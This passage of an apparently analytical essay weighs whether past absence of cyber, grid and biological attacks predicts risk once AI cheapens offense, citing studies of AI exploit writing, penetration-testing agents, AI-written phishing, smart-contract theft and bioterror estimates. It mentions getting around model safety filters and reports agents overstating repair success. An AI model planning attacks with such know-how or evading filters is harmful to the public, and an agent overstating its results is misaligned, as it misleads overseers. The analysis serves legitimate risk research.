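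The $25 doesn't include Kues's own time and skill, including a day spent working out what the model had done, or what other people spent on similar attempts that failed. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* points out that another person could run the same model on the same code and find nothing. If only one such search in 100 succeeded, the average cost per success would be $2,500, still far below $500,000.

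A broker's price for an exploit reflects more than the cost of producing it, though. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that it also depends on how scarce the exploit is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to get the same result. If AI made WordPress exploits common, brokers would presumably pay less for them, so the income from building exploits to sell could fall along with the cost.

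#### Getting a model that will do it

Companies that sell access to models use safeguards to try to stop customers from using the models for attacks. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with these safeguards off. When they tried GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters and ordinary instructions, the filters blocked every attempt, usually before the agent had done anything. A criminal would have to get around the filters or use a model without them.

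*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious choice for criminals. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) paired one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with software designed to help it write exploits. The system solved 79 of 225 tasks from ExploitGym and produced working exploits for about $53 each. GLM-5.2 is well behind the best models. It scored 21.4 on a different test of exploit writing, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* That paper also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. Filters on the best models may therefore keep a given ability from criminals for months, but probably not for years.

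### Agents against professional testers

Exploit tests leave out much of an attacker's work, such as exploring an unfamiliar network and deciding what to try. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten professionals and several AI agents could find weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, with nine valid findings in ten hours.

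In the same study, the version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Another version cost $18 an hour and beat five of the ten professionals, but almost half of what it submitted was wrong.

At those rates, ten hours of work would have cost about $66 per valid finding for the better version of ARTEMIS, $30 for the cheaper one, and $46 for the professional who placed first. The comparison is rough because the findings were not equally serious. In 2025, agents cost about as much as good professionals for this work. The models are now more than a year old, and Mythos Preview's results suggest that the comparison would be different today.

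The agents also missed different weaknesses than the people did. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over certain Windows machines, which ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with graphical interfaces. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their web browsers wouldn't load its page. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS could assign a separate agent to each lead, with up to eight running at once. Some weaknesses may have no observed attacks only because people found them awkward to exploit for reasons like these.

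The network's defenders knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so a real attacker would have had a harder time.

### Personalised phishing

Language models can now personalise phishing emails. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this on 101 participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). An AI tool looked up each person online and wrote them an email, and 54% clicked the link. Emails written by human experts also got clicks from 54%, and generic emails from 12%.

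Suppose each click earns an attacker $1 on average. Personalising an email then adds 42 cents to its expected revenue. An attacker who paid someone $30 for half an hour's research would lose nearly all of it, but one who paid 10 cents to have a model do the research would gain 32 cents. In Herley's spam example, personalising an email would have added less than 0.003 cents, so even a model costing a tenth of a cent per email would have been far too expensive. The people newly at risk are those who would earn an attacker more than a spam victim would, but not enough to cover half an hour of a criminal's time.

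If Herley is right, Nigerian scammers tell an absurd story to discourage replies from doubtful people, who would take time to write to and then drop out. A scammer whose model answers every email for almost nothing could tell a believable story instead.

Getting someone to click is only part of a phishing attack. TrustedSec notes that a well-written message doesn't help an attacker get past a security key that won't work on a fake site, or a computer that blocks unapproved programs.

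### Costs that fall less

**Reaching the system.** An attacker can test a public website at any time, but needs a password, a connection or another flaw to reach a vulnerable machine on an internal network. AI models often underestimate this barrier. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview rated eight flaws in public advisories as critical, and only one kept that rating after outsiders scored them. One of the others scored 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal login.

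Still, few organisations enforce their rules consistently. TrustedSec describes years of exceptions, old systems and half-finished projects, and expects AI to make the gaps much easier to find. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious, which agents may simply work through, from defences that are hard barriers. A clean record should be a much better guide to the risk from agents if it came from a hard barrier than if it depended on human attackers giving up on tedious work.

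For about $3, Carlini and colleagues had a model operate a popular bank's website and send $500 to a chosen account. But the bank normally asks customers to confirm a payment to someone new, so a thief without the customer's phone or other device could not have completed the transfer. AI could recruit money mules cheaply, but if most mules still make only one transfer, a thief would need a new one almost every time they cashed out. Cheaper AI may therefore increase blackmail more than bank theft, because blackmail victims send the money themselves.

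Some attacks require physical work, such as plugging a device into a machine that isn't on any network or collecting cash from a machine in the street. An AI agent could plan the work and even hire a person to do it, but it would have to pay that person roughly what a human criminal would pay.

**Avoiding arrest.** Murphy and Stone argue that fear of prison prevents many attacks that would otherwise be profitable. AI agents may lower the risk of arrest per attack, since investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as reusing the same malware, and an agent might not share those habits. But the risk adds up over many attacks. If each attack carried a 0.1% chance of arrest, someone who used agents to carry out 1,000 attacks would have a 63% chance of being caught at least once.

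### Why attacks could rise suddenly

The cost of an attack can fall steadily for a long time with no effect on the number of attacks, and then a small further fall can have a large effect. Suppose there are thousands of small firms, each worth between $400 and $500 to an attacker, with the values spread evenly. An attack costs $1,000 at first and gets 10% cheaper every month. After six months it costs $531 and nobody attacks. After seven months it costs $478, and 22% of the firms are worth attacking. That share rises to 70% after eight months and 100% after nine.

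Someone who looked at the record after six months would see no attacks and might conclude that cheaper AI had made no difference.

The rise is sudden in this example because the firms are worth similar amounts. If their values ranged from $10 to $1 million, the rise would be gradual. But costs can also fall suddenly. In the Firefox test, one new model raised the success rate from under 1% to 72%.

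Attackers may also be slow to notice that a type of attack has become profitable. Allodi and colleagues found that attackers reuse the same exploits for years. But once one group has built a system that works, others can copy or rent it, which would make the eventual rise in attacks steeper.

### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same models, and a fix can protect every user of a program at once. In the break-even example, the cheaper exploit reduced the number of users a program needed for an attack to break even from 100,000 to 1,000. If faster patching meant that 99% of users had the fix before the exploit was ready, only 1% would be left to attack, and the program would again need 100,000 users for the attack to break even.

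Some evidence suggests that large projects can do this. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after Mythos Preview had found 271 for a single release. Carlini and colleagues expect a difficult period first, but in the long run they expect defenders to gain more than attackers, as they think happened with fuzzers.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) scored seven AI systems on attacking and repairing five pieces of flawed software. Details of the flaws and their fixes weren't public, so the systems couldn't look up the answers. Repair scores were higher than attack scores for two of the five pieces and lower for the other three, including two where no system scored anything for repair. Attack and repair had different scoring rules, and the researchers chose software they knew well, so the results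 can't show which side has the advantage in general.

The tests show that AI agents' repairs are often incomplete. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, another one still worked in 92 of 524 tests. Agents also overstated their success, falling short of full marks in nine of the 12 cases where they claimed a complete repair. In a separate experiment, an attacker that could read and respond to each repair won 115 of 117 rounds, although some of those wins came from repairs that broke the software.

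For many projects, people are now the bottleneck in fixing flaws. Somebody has to check each report, write or review the fix and release it, and the effort this takes has not fallen as quickly as the effort needed to find flaws. This is probably one reason Anthropic knew of patches for so few of the flaws it had disclosed.

Users then have to install the fix. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They argue that many firms have spent little on security because attackers had little reason to target them. This was often reasonable, but it becomes riskier as attacks get cheaper, and such firms tend to spend more only after an attack.

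## Comparing attackers to an efficient market

In an efficient market, no easy profit goes unclaimed, because traders buy any obviously underpriced share until the bargain is gone. Some people think of attackers in the same way. They reason that if a weakness were worth exploiting, somebody would have exploited it already, so one that has gone unexploited for years must not be worth the trouble.

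The comparison is attractive because it would spare an analyst from checking whether skilled people knew of a particular weakness and were willing to use it. The analyst could rely on competition to produce such people. The main explanation left for a lack of recorded attacks would be that attacking wasn't worthwhile, either because it was hard or because there was little to gain.

### A vendor's version

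Hansen (2025), in *Do financially motivated hacking groups innovate?*, a post on the blog of the security company Root Evidence, attributes attackers' use of so few known flaws to "market efficiency". Hansen cites a finding that attackers had publicly exploited only 1.1% (about 3,000) of the flaws catalogued between 2014 and 2023, although 31% had publicly available demonstration code. This is a vendor's view, and the post ends by advising defenders to concentrate on the flaws that attackers use.

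Hansen's reason is that new exploits are expensive and old ones are plentiful, much as in the work-averse attacker model. This makes criminals efficient in the sense that they keep costs down. An efficient market would also have found every profitable opportunity, and criminals' reliance on attacks that already make money doesn't show that no other attack would.

Hansen's claim also covers only hackers who want money, not governments, terrorists or activists. Hansen cites a Google estimate that financially motivated groups accounted for only about 17% of zero-day exploits. Most of the rest were used for espionage, so much of the use of new flaws happens outside the market Hansen describes.

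### What the comparison needs

Economists don't expect every market to be efficient. *Economics*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a proof by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu that markets give efficient outcomes under certain conditions. Buyers and sellers must have full property rights and complete information, they must be rational, and transactions must cost almost nothing. (Efficiency here means that no change could help one person without hurting another, which is a different idea from leaving no bargains. But bargains also last longer when information is poor or trading is expensive.)

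For attackers to have used every weakness worth using, something like the following would have to be true:

- Many competitors know enough to recognise a good opportunity.
- Joining them costs little.
- Anyone who finds an opportunity is free to act on it.
- Attackers quickly learn whether an attack works.
- They can collect the gain.

#### Competitors and entry costs

*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) provides some of the best evidence on the first two conditions. Allodi got into a Russian market for exploits and watched it for several years. In 2011 anyone could register. After the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the market expelled its inactive members and began to vet new ones. Applicants needed a trusted member to vouch for them or a reputation among Russian hackers. Allodi spent more than six months building an identity on related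 forums to get back in.

Once inside, a criminal could buy exploits cheaply. Renting an exploit kit for three weeks cost about $700 on average, and the most expensive package of any kind cost $8,000. But all 55 exploits Allodi recorded were for flaws already in a public database, and half reached the market more than three months after the flaw was published. Buyers were competing to use old flaws, and hardly anyone there was selling newly discovered ones. We can therefore learn a lot from this market about whether criminals would use a publicly known flaw, but very little about whether anyone had looked for an unknown one.

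#### Freedom to act

Anyone who notices a cheap share can buy it, but a security engineer who notices a flaw in a bank's software can't legally use it to take money, and most engineers wouldn't want to. The law keeps most skilled people out of this market. They can report flaws, sometimes for a reward called a *bug bounty*, but the bounty is usually much less than a thief could steal.

Excluding most potential attackers matters less if the weakness is easy to find. A few well-funded traders can correct a share price, and one thief can empty an account. But if finding the weakness takes rare skills, excluding most people with those skills could mean that nobody who would exploit it ever looks for it.

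#### Feedback and payment

The last two conditions vary a lot between attacks. A ransomware gang finds out within days whether a victim will pay. Someone planning to rob bank accounts may fail hundreds of times without learning whether the plan is bad, and then needs money mules to keep what they steal.

### Why some opportunities go unfound

Even financial markets must leave some bargains, because finding them costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) explains why. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price. Nobody would then pay for research, and prices would stop reflecting it. A stable market therefore has to leave enough mispricing to reward the people who do the research, which Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium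 degree of disequilibrium".

In their model, a trader can pay a cost *c* to learn part of what determines an asset's return. The others see only the price, which tells them something because the informed traders' buying and selling moves it. Traders change groups until both groups do equally well. If some traders pay and others don't, the result is:

variance of the return for someone who sees only the price ÷ variance for someone who paid = e^(2*ac*)

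Variance measures how uncertain each trader still is about the return, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *c* is the cost of research. If *a* × *c* is 0.1, traders who see only the price face 22% more variance than those who paid for research. If research becomes ten times cheaper, the gap shrinks to 2%. Cheaper research makes the market more efficient, but some gap remains as long as research costs anything.

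Looking for flaws also costs money. If attackers had already used every flaw worth using, further searching would waste money, so they would stop, and flaws in the next piece of software would go unfound. In practice, we should expect there to be unfound flaws that would cost more to find than they are worth, even if some would be very easy to exploit once found.

Attackers are probably less efficient than traders in one respect. In the model, uninformed traders get some of the benefit of other people's research for free, because they can see the price. An unexploited flaw has no price, so if one gang spends a year searching a program and finds nothing, other gangs usually don't hear about it. If the gang does find a flaw, the others learn of it only when somebody notices the attack or the gang sells the exploit.

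### Why known opportunities can last

Prices can also stay wrong even when experts know it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two contracts for the same German bonds, one selling for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader can buy the cheap one, sell the expensive one and wait for the prices to meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay the exchange 5,000 marks at once. A trader who can't raise the money has to close the trade at a loss, even though the prices would have met later.

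The trader is often investing money for people who may not understand the trade. They see only a loss, so they may withdraw their money just when the opportunity has become twice as good. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that this kind of trading, which is supposed to correct prices, is least effective when prices are most wrong.

Some attackers have similar problems. A difficult attack may need months of work by a few specialists before it earns anything, and whoever is paying them may not be able to tell slow progress from failure. So a weakness could go unexploited even though skilled people know of it and expect attacking it to be profitable on average. The parallel is loose, because Shleifer and Vishny's trader can lose money when other people's mistakes temporarily get worse, whereas a finished exploit usually either works or doesn't.

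### Efficiency at yesterday's costs

Even if attackers had efficiently found and used everything that was profitable to exploit, what was profitable depended on what searching and attacking cost at the time. Anderson's chapter gives an example from the coal trade. When coal sold for nine shillings a ton in 1870, the least productive mines still in business could only just survive at that price. If the price had risen, more mines would have opened, so a mine that was closed in 1870 could still have had plenty of coal in it.

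AI makes searching for flaws cheaper, so, just as if the payoff had risen, flaws that weren't worth looking for before can become profitable to find. Attackers would have to search again before anyone could say that no profitable flaws were left.

### Smart contracts

The closest real example of an efficient market for attacks is probably theft from *smart contracts*, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain (a public ledger kept by many computers). Anyone can see the transactions and often the program's source code. An attacker can copy the ledger to their own computer and safely test an exploit as many times as they like. If the real attack works, they receive cryptocurrency almost at once. In November 2025, for example, an attacker used a rounding error to take over $120 million from users of the trading service Balancer.

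People can see a transaction on a blockchain without understanding it. *The Price of Processing* (Azar, Olivas and Sinha, 2025) studied token prices after thefts from the services that issued the tokens. The tokens lost about 27% of their value within 24 hours on average, and about 36% of that fall came before anyone announced the theft. The transactions were already on the ledger, but only some traders had worked out what they meant, and some of the early sellers may have been the hackers. If it takes skill to recognise a theft that has already happened, it is presumably harder to recognise a flaw that nobody has used.

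#### A search of 2,849 contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic, tested how much AI agents could earn by searching contracts with no known flaws. They started with more than nine million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 for actively traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available to trade, and had agents attack each one in a simulation.

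Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. One contract had a function that was supposed to calculate a user's rewards but also credited the user with extra tokens every time it ran. The other let anyone collect fees by naming themselves as the recipient. GPT-5's runs cost $1.22 each, or $3,476 in total, so the search made a profit of $218.

That is about 6%, before counting anybody's time. Almost no profit was left at GPT-5's prices, which looks a lot like an efficient market. But the first flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, more than five times the cost of the whole search, and it was still there in October. An anonymous volunteer eventually rescued the money. A real attacker used the second flaw four days after the agent found it. People were clearly searching these contracts, but not thoroughly enough to collect $19,000 from a simple mistake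 in public code.

If each run had cost half as much, exploiting the same two flaws would also have made nine times the profit, $1,956. Each agent tried each contract only once, so the agents may well have missed other flaws.

Xiao and colleagues also tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had stolen from between 2020 and 2025, and the models produced working exploits for 207 of them. These tests show that agents can repeat many human thefts, but they don't measure how much an agent would earn by searching for vulnerable contracts, because every contract in the set was already known to be vulnerable. In a newer test, *CyberChainBench* (2026), the agent also gets a hint about which file or function to read.

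*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) also reports much worse results on real incidents. The best agent earned 61% of the points on 16 prepared exploit tasks, but none of five agents produced a profitable end-to-end exploit on 22 real incidents. This is good evidence against assuming that any agent could have robbed these contracts. It is weaker evidence about current agents, because the models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview far outperformed in the Firefox test.

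#### When searching pays

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built an agent that found working exploits for 26 of 36 past thefts. They also calculated how valuable a flaw has to be before it is worth searching for. Suppose an attacker and a defender use the same agent, and each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. Let *c* be the cost of scanning one contract, *ρ* the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw and *V* what a thief could take. The attacker's expected profit per scan is:

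*ρV*/2 − *c*

Setting this to zero gives a break-even value of 2*c*/*ρ*. If a scan costs $3 and one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, the break-even value is $6,000. A defender who receives a bounty of 10% of *V* breaks even only if the flaw is worth ten times as much, or $60,000. If only one contract in 100,000 is exploitable, these break-even values rise to $600,000 and $6 million.

So thieves have a reason to search for flaws worth between $6,000 and $60,000, but bounty hunters don't. A $100,000 theft would also fund about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would fund about 3,300.

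Gervais and Zhou worry that attackers will have the advantage, but the defender they consider works for a bounty. An owner who would lose the full amount has as much at stake as the thief, and can scan the contract before anyone else sees it. Because the owner doesn't have to race anyone, they break even at *c*/*ρ*, or $3,000. The outlook is therefore much worse for contracts whose owners no longer monitor them.

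The same formula helps explain why Xiao and colleagues' agent made so little. If a rival had beaten it to one of two equally valuable flaws, the agent's income would have fallen to about $1,847 and it would have lost more than $1,600. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, each searcher can expect to find less as more people search, and some will stop before all the flaws are found.

Gervais and Zhou could also measure how long 18 of the past flaws were open to attack before somebody used them. Three lasted an hour or less, but half lasted more than 24 days. In an efficient market, attackers would have to act much faster than that, because a thief gets paid so quickly.

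### Thefts from old contracts

In January 2026 an attacker took about $26 million in the cryptocurrency ether from Truebit, according to Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026). A number in the contract could overflow, or become too large for the program to store correctly, which let the attacker create huge quantities of Truebit's token and exchange them for ether. The flaw had existed since the contract launched almost five years earlier.

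The contract had once held almost 44,000 ether, worth about $140 million, but the attacker got only 8,535. It is much more likely that no thief had found the flaw earlier than that someone had known of it for years and waited. Anyone who waited would have seen four-fifths of the money leave and risked losing the rest to another thief. Automated programs copied the attack soon afterwards, so there were many competitors once the method was visible.

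Truebit met nearly all the conditions for comparing attackers to an efficient market, including a large sum to steal, instant payment and many thieves who would have wanted the money. The contract was flawed, but an analyst in December 2025 could have cited almost five years without a theft as strong evidence that it was sound.

Attackers have robbed other old contracts too. CryptoSlate's *The next DeFi drain could come from legacy contracts everyone forgot* reports that an attacker took about $1.34 million from pools that the trading service Raydium had retired years before, and counts at least eight similar thefts since March 2025. Three of those thefts happened in May 2026, with losses from about $0.1 million to $1.9 million, according to the table in Digital Money Box's reprint of the article.

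DL News reported that several security researchers suspected AI had helped to find the Truebit flaw, but this was speculation. A person could have found it by going back over old code. Either way, the thefts suggest that the earlier search was incomplete and that someone has now resumed it. One expert told DL News that if attackers can keep rescanning old contracts, "dormant risk becomes active risk again". But we don't know how many old contracts attackers have searched without finding anything, so we can't infer from a list of thefts what share of old contracts are unsafe.

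### Where the comparison still works

When an attack is cheap, well known and lucrative, competition among attackers is a good reason to treat a lack of observed attacks as evidence of low risk. Suppose a working exploit for a common program has been on sale for $400 for a year, and victims can pay a ransom in cryptocurrency. If criminals still hardly use the exploit, ignorance and its price are poor explanations. Something else is probably stopping them, such as a defence that blocks the attack after the break-in, and it may well stop AI agents too.

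The inference gets weaker as attacks become more expensive. Allodi found that the odds of attackers using an exploit on a large scale halved each time its price doubled. At that rate, if an exploit costing $100 had an 80% chance of widespread use, one costing $8,000 would have about a 5% chance. These numbers come from a single market, and price may partly reflect other factors, such as the exploit's age. But if they are even roughly right, it isn't surprising when nobody uses an expensive exploit on a large scale, and we can't conclude much from that about how well it works.

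The argument also requires the attack to be well known, and it failed for Truebit because the attack wasn't. A large reward gives people a reason to search, but it doesn't guarantee that they have searched the right place.

The comparison is least useful for an attack such as one on an unusual type of substation, which might take a specialist six months to prepare and bring in no money. Whether anyone would have tried it depends on motives that a theory about profits doesn't cover.

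## Whether those able to attack wanted to

Premise 3 is that the people who could have attacked were willing to. This is usually a safe assumption for theft, because there are plenty of thieves. But causing a blackout or an epidemic requires someone who wants the damage itself or hopes to gain from it politically. For these attacks, premises 2 and 3 are hard to separate, because the attack is worthwhile only to people with such a motive.

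There may be no recorded attacks of this kind because hardly anyone had the motive, or because those who did feared the response or had a better way to get what they wanted.

### The overlap of skill and malice

Suppose 1,000 people could carry out some attack, and one person in 100,000 would be willing to. If skill and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people who are both able and willing is 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01. There is a 99% chance that no such person exists, so the record will almost certainly show no attacks, even if all 1,000 would find the attack easy. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, such a record would lower a 50% probability that the weakness is exploitable by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

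Now suppose AI makes a million people able to carry out the attack. The expected number of attackers rises to 10, and the chance that there are none falls to about one in 22,000, even though people are no more violent than before and the system is the same. The Center for AI Safety expects AI to have roughly this effect on cyberattacks, letting more people launch them by lowering the skill required.

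The assumption that skill and willingness are unrelated may well be wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about the "disturbed loner", as Gizmodo quotes him, who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill. If long training tends to exclude such people, a larger share of the million would be willing to attack than of the original 1,000. If one in 10,000 were willing, the million would include 100 attackers.

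But the same essay, in extracts that VandeHei and Allen published in January 2026, mentions evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. That weakens the idea that education itself filters out violent people. The narrower skills needed for a particular attack may still filter them out, since a terrorist with an engineering degree can't necessarily work with viruses.

### The power grid

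GovAI's study of the US power grid looks at an attack that is very hard to carry out and that the most capable attackers have strong reasons to avoid. A blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. The worst grid cyberattack so far caused about a ten-thousandth of that disruption, equivalent to 70,000 people losing power for a day.

The study examines two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascade, in which failures spread from one part of the grid to the next, and then stop the operators from restoring power. The main constraint on both seems to be the capacity to coordinate people with different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical obstacle.

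Coordination is demanding because many operations must all succeed. If a blackout requires 50 operations, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all 50 work is about 0.5%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 60%. A real attacker could plan spare operations, so these figures are too low, but a group that can break into one utility may still be far from able to black out a third of the country.

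AI agents might be able to coordinate the many operations needed for a nationwide blackout. GovAI replies that AI good enough to let less skilled groups cause a $100 billion blackout would probably create worse risks in other areas first. It therefore thinks this scenario is a poor trigger for costly grid-specific precautions. Attacks that do $10 billion of damage look easier, and GovAI suggests that this amount may be a more useful warning level. The absence of a nationwide blackout is weak evidence about these smaller attacks, since an attacker might manage a few operations but not a hundred.

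#### Why capable states hold back

The most capable states may already be able to cause the $100 billion blackout. GovAI thinks that fear of retaliation or escalation makes them considerably less willing to do so outside a war, and that it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

Simple arithmetic shows why the effect could be small. For a government considering an attack:

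expected gain = value of the damage − cost of the attack − (chance that the victim identifies the attacker × cost of retaliation)

Suppose a government values the damage from an attack at $10 billion, the attack costs $10 million, and retaliation would cost the government $100 billion. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of being identified is above 9.99%. If AI cuts the cost of the attack a hundredfold, to $100,000, that threshold rises only to just under 10%. AI would matter much more if it helped attackers to hide, because a 5% chance of identification would leave an expected gain of about $5 billion.

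Some evidence suggests that states have access they don't use for sabotage. ISA, a trade association, reports that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days in the network of a Massachusetts power utility in 2023, collecting data on the systems that control the grid. An expert named Bort told Fox News that the Chinese had been in American civilian infrastructure since 2010 and "haven't done anything yet". Blacking out a region takes much more than network access, so this isn't proof of restraint. But the difficulty of getting in can't explain why the Massachusetts utility wasn't sabotaged.

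Deterrence may also limit the size of attacks without preventing them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a state that wants to have a way ready to cut off a large part of the US grid in a future crisis. The state aims to do billions of dollars of damage but stay below the level that would unequivocally trigger retaliation. In this scenario, about a million customers lose power. The model assumes this intention, though the assumption is plausible.

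The threat of retaliation deters less in wartime because the victim is already retaliating. In 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian hackers shut down a minor British power plant for several days, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*.

#### Criminals and terrorists

Criminals have to fear arrest, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that even those living under a friendly government probably know its tolerance has limits. It also lists attacks that went ahead anyway, including those on hospitals and the Colonial fuel pipeline. Fear of punishment has evidently not been enough to deter people who expect a ransom from attacking critical infrastructure.

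Terrorists may be harder to deter than states. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that small groups may be more willing to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. A terrorist group may have no cities or power stations of its own for a victim to threaten. Until now such groups have presumably lacked the skills and staff to attack many utilities at once, while the states that had them feared the consequences. If that is why attacks have not been observed, their absence is a poor guide to what will happen once terrorists can pay for AI that has the skills.

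### Why biological attacks are rare

Biological attacks have an even shorter record. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. Batalis said that with so few cases, it is very hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. The only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s was a series of anthrax letters in 2001, which killed five people.

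Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the absence of attacks. According to Transformer, US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedical science, or about 250,000 since the anthrax letters at that rate. If all these people could have carried out a fatal attack and none did, the rule of three limits the share who would do so to about one in 83,000. If only 5% of them could have, the limit for that group rises to about one in 4,200. Both limits apply only to people with this training.

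#### What practitioners say

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why attacks are so rare. They said biological weapons are hard to make and also work badly as weapons. An attacker can't control when a disease spreads or whom it reaches, and a vaccination programme to protect the attacker's own side would be hard to hide. For almost any practical aim, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable.

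AI could help with some of the work of making a biological weapon, but Olvera notes that it also helps people use the alternatives. If AI makes everything easier to the same degree, someone who would have chosen a bomb will probably still choose a bomb. This is a good argument about people who choose weapons sensibly, but it is weaker for those with a particular fascination with disease. It would also weaken if someone made a biological weapon that could be aimed.

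The experts gave very different estimates of how many people in the US could carry out an attack with an engineered virus. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND started with about 100,000 people in academic biology, excluded those without the necessary skills or equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. Including private companies could multiply this by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, a biosecurity expert, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and arrived at 40 to 70. The two disagreed mainly about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice a long secret project.

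The record can't show whether Sharkey or Montague is right. If one capable person in 100,000 were willing to attack, we would expect 0.1 attackers among Sharkey's 10,000 people and 0.0007 among Montague's 70. A record with no attacks would be likely in either case.

But the disagreement affects what we can infer about AI risk. If Sharkey is right, thousands of people have long been able to attack and haven't, so willingness must be fairly rare among them. If Montague is right, almost nobody has been able to, and we can learn hardly anything from the record about what would happen if AI removed the step that makes attacking so hard.

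#### People who would not have made a smaller attack

In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (jefftk 2023), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argues that past attacks are a poor guide because better tools will bring in different people. Kaufman considers people who believe the planet would be better off without humans. Most of them would see no point in an attack that killed a few hundred, because it would cause suffering without achieving anything they want. They might act only if they had a real chance of killing everyone. The record of smaller attacks would then contain none by such people, however many there were.

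This is compatible with much of what Olvera's experts say. A weapon that spreads out of control is useless for winning a war or extracting a concession, but that wouldn't deter someone who wants it to reach everyone.

The argument is weakest on how many such people there are. Kaufman says the belief isn't common but isn't very rare either, and doesn't estimate how many who hold it would spend years preparing to kill everyone they know. If the argument is right, the lack of earlier attempts is evidence neither for nor against the existence of these people. The best-known group with apocalyptic beliefs, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, doesn't fit the pattern well, because it was willing to carry out an attack that had no chance of ending the world. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people.

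#### An estimate of the yearly risk

Righetti (2025), in the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how many people have both the ability and the intent to attack. The model covers epidemics that a single person or a very small group starts deliberately. It multiplies the number of people who could make a suitable virus without getting caught by the share who would try in a given year, and by a 20% chance that an attack starts an epidemic.

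Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make such a virus and also helps with planning. The estimates for that future assume no new safeguards.

| | Without this AI help | With this AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
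| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, reviewed the work. Their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1% and 0.6% a year.

In the model, the number of people able to attack rises elevenfold but the yearly risk rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the people who gain the ability are less likely to try. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try each year. For science graduates, the estimate is 0.03 in a million without AI and 0.06 with it, and for everyone else it is lower still. Over 30 years, 0.3 in a million per year comes to about one in 110,000, close to the figure in the example of the 1,000 capable people.

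Righetti's view is the opposite of Amodei's worry about the disturbed loner. The two views may be closer than they look, because Righetti is estimating who would try this particular weapon, and violent people with no background in biology might prefer another. But nobody has good data on either point. If the people newly able to attack were as willing as the biologists, the risk would rise by more than elevenfold.

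The historical record is weak evidence for or against these estimates. The chance of 25 years with no such epidemic is 96% if the risk is 0.15% a year, and still 78% if the risk is 1.0%. So even if AI raised the risk sevenfold now, it would not be surprising to see no such epidemic by 2050.

### A trial of AI help for novices

These estimates depend on whether AI makes more people able to do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this on 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. The participants had eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

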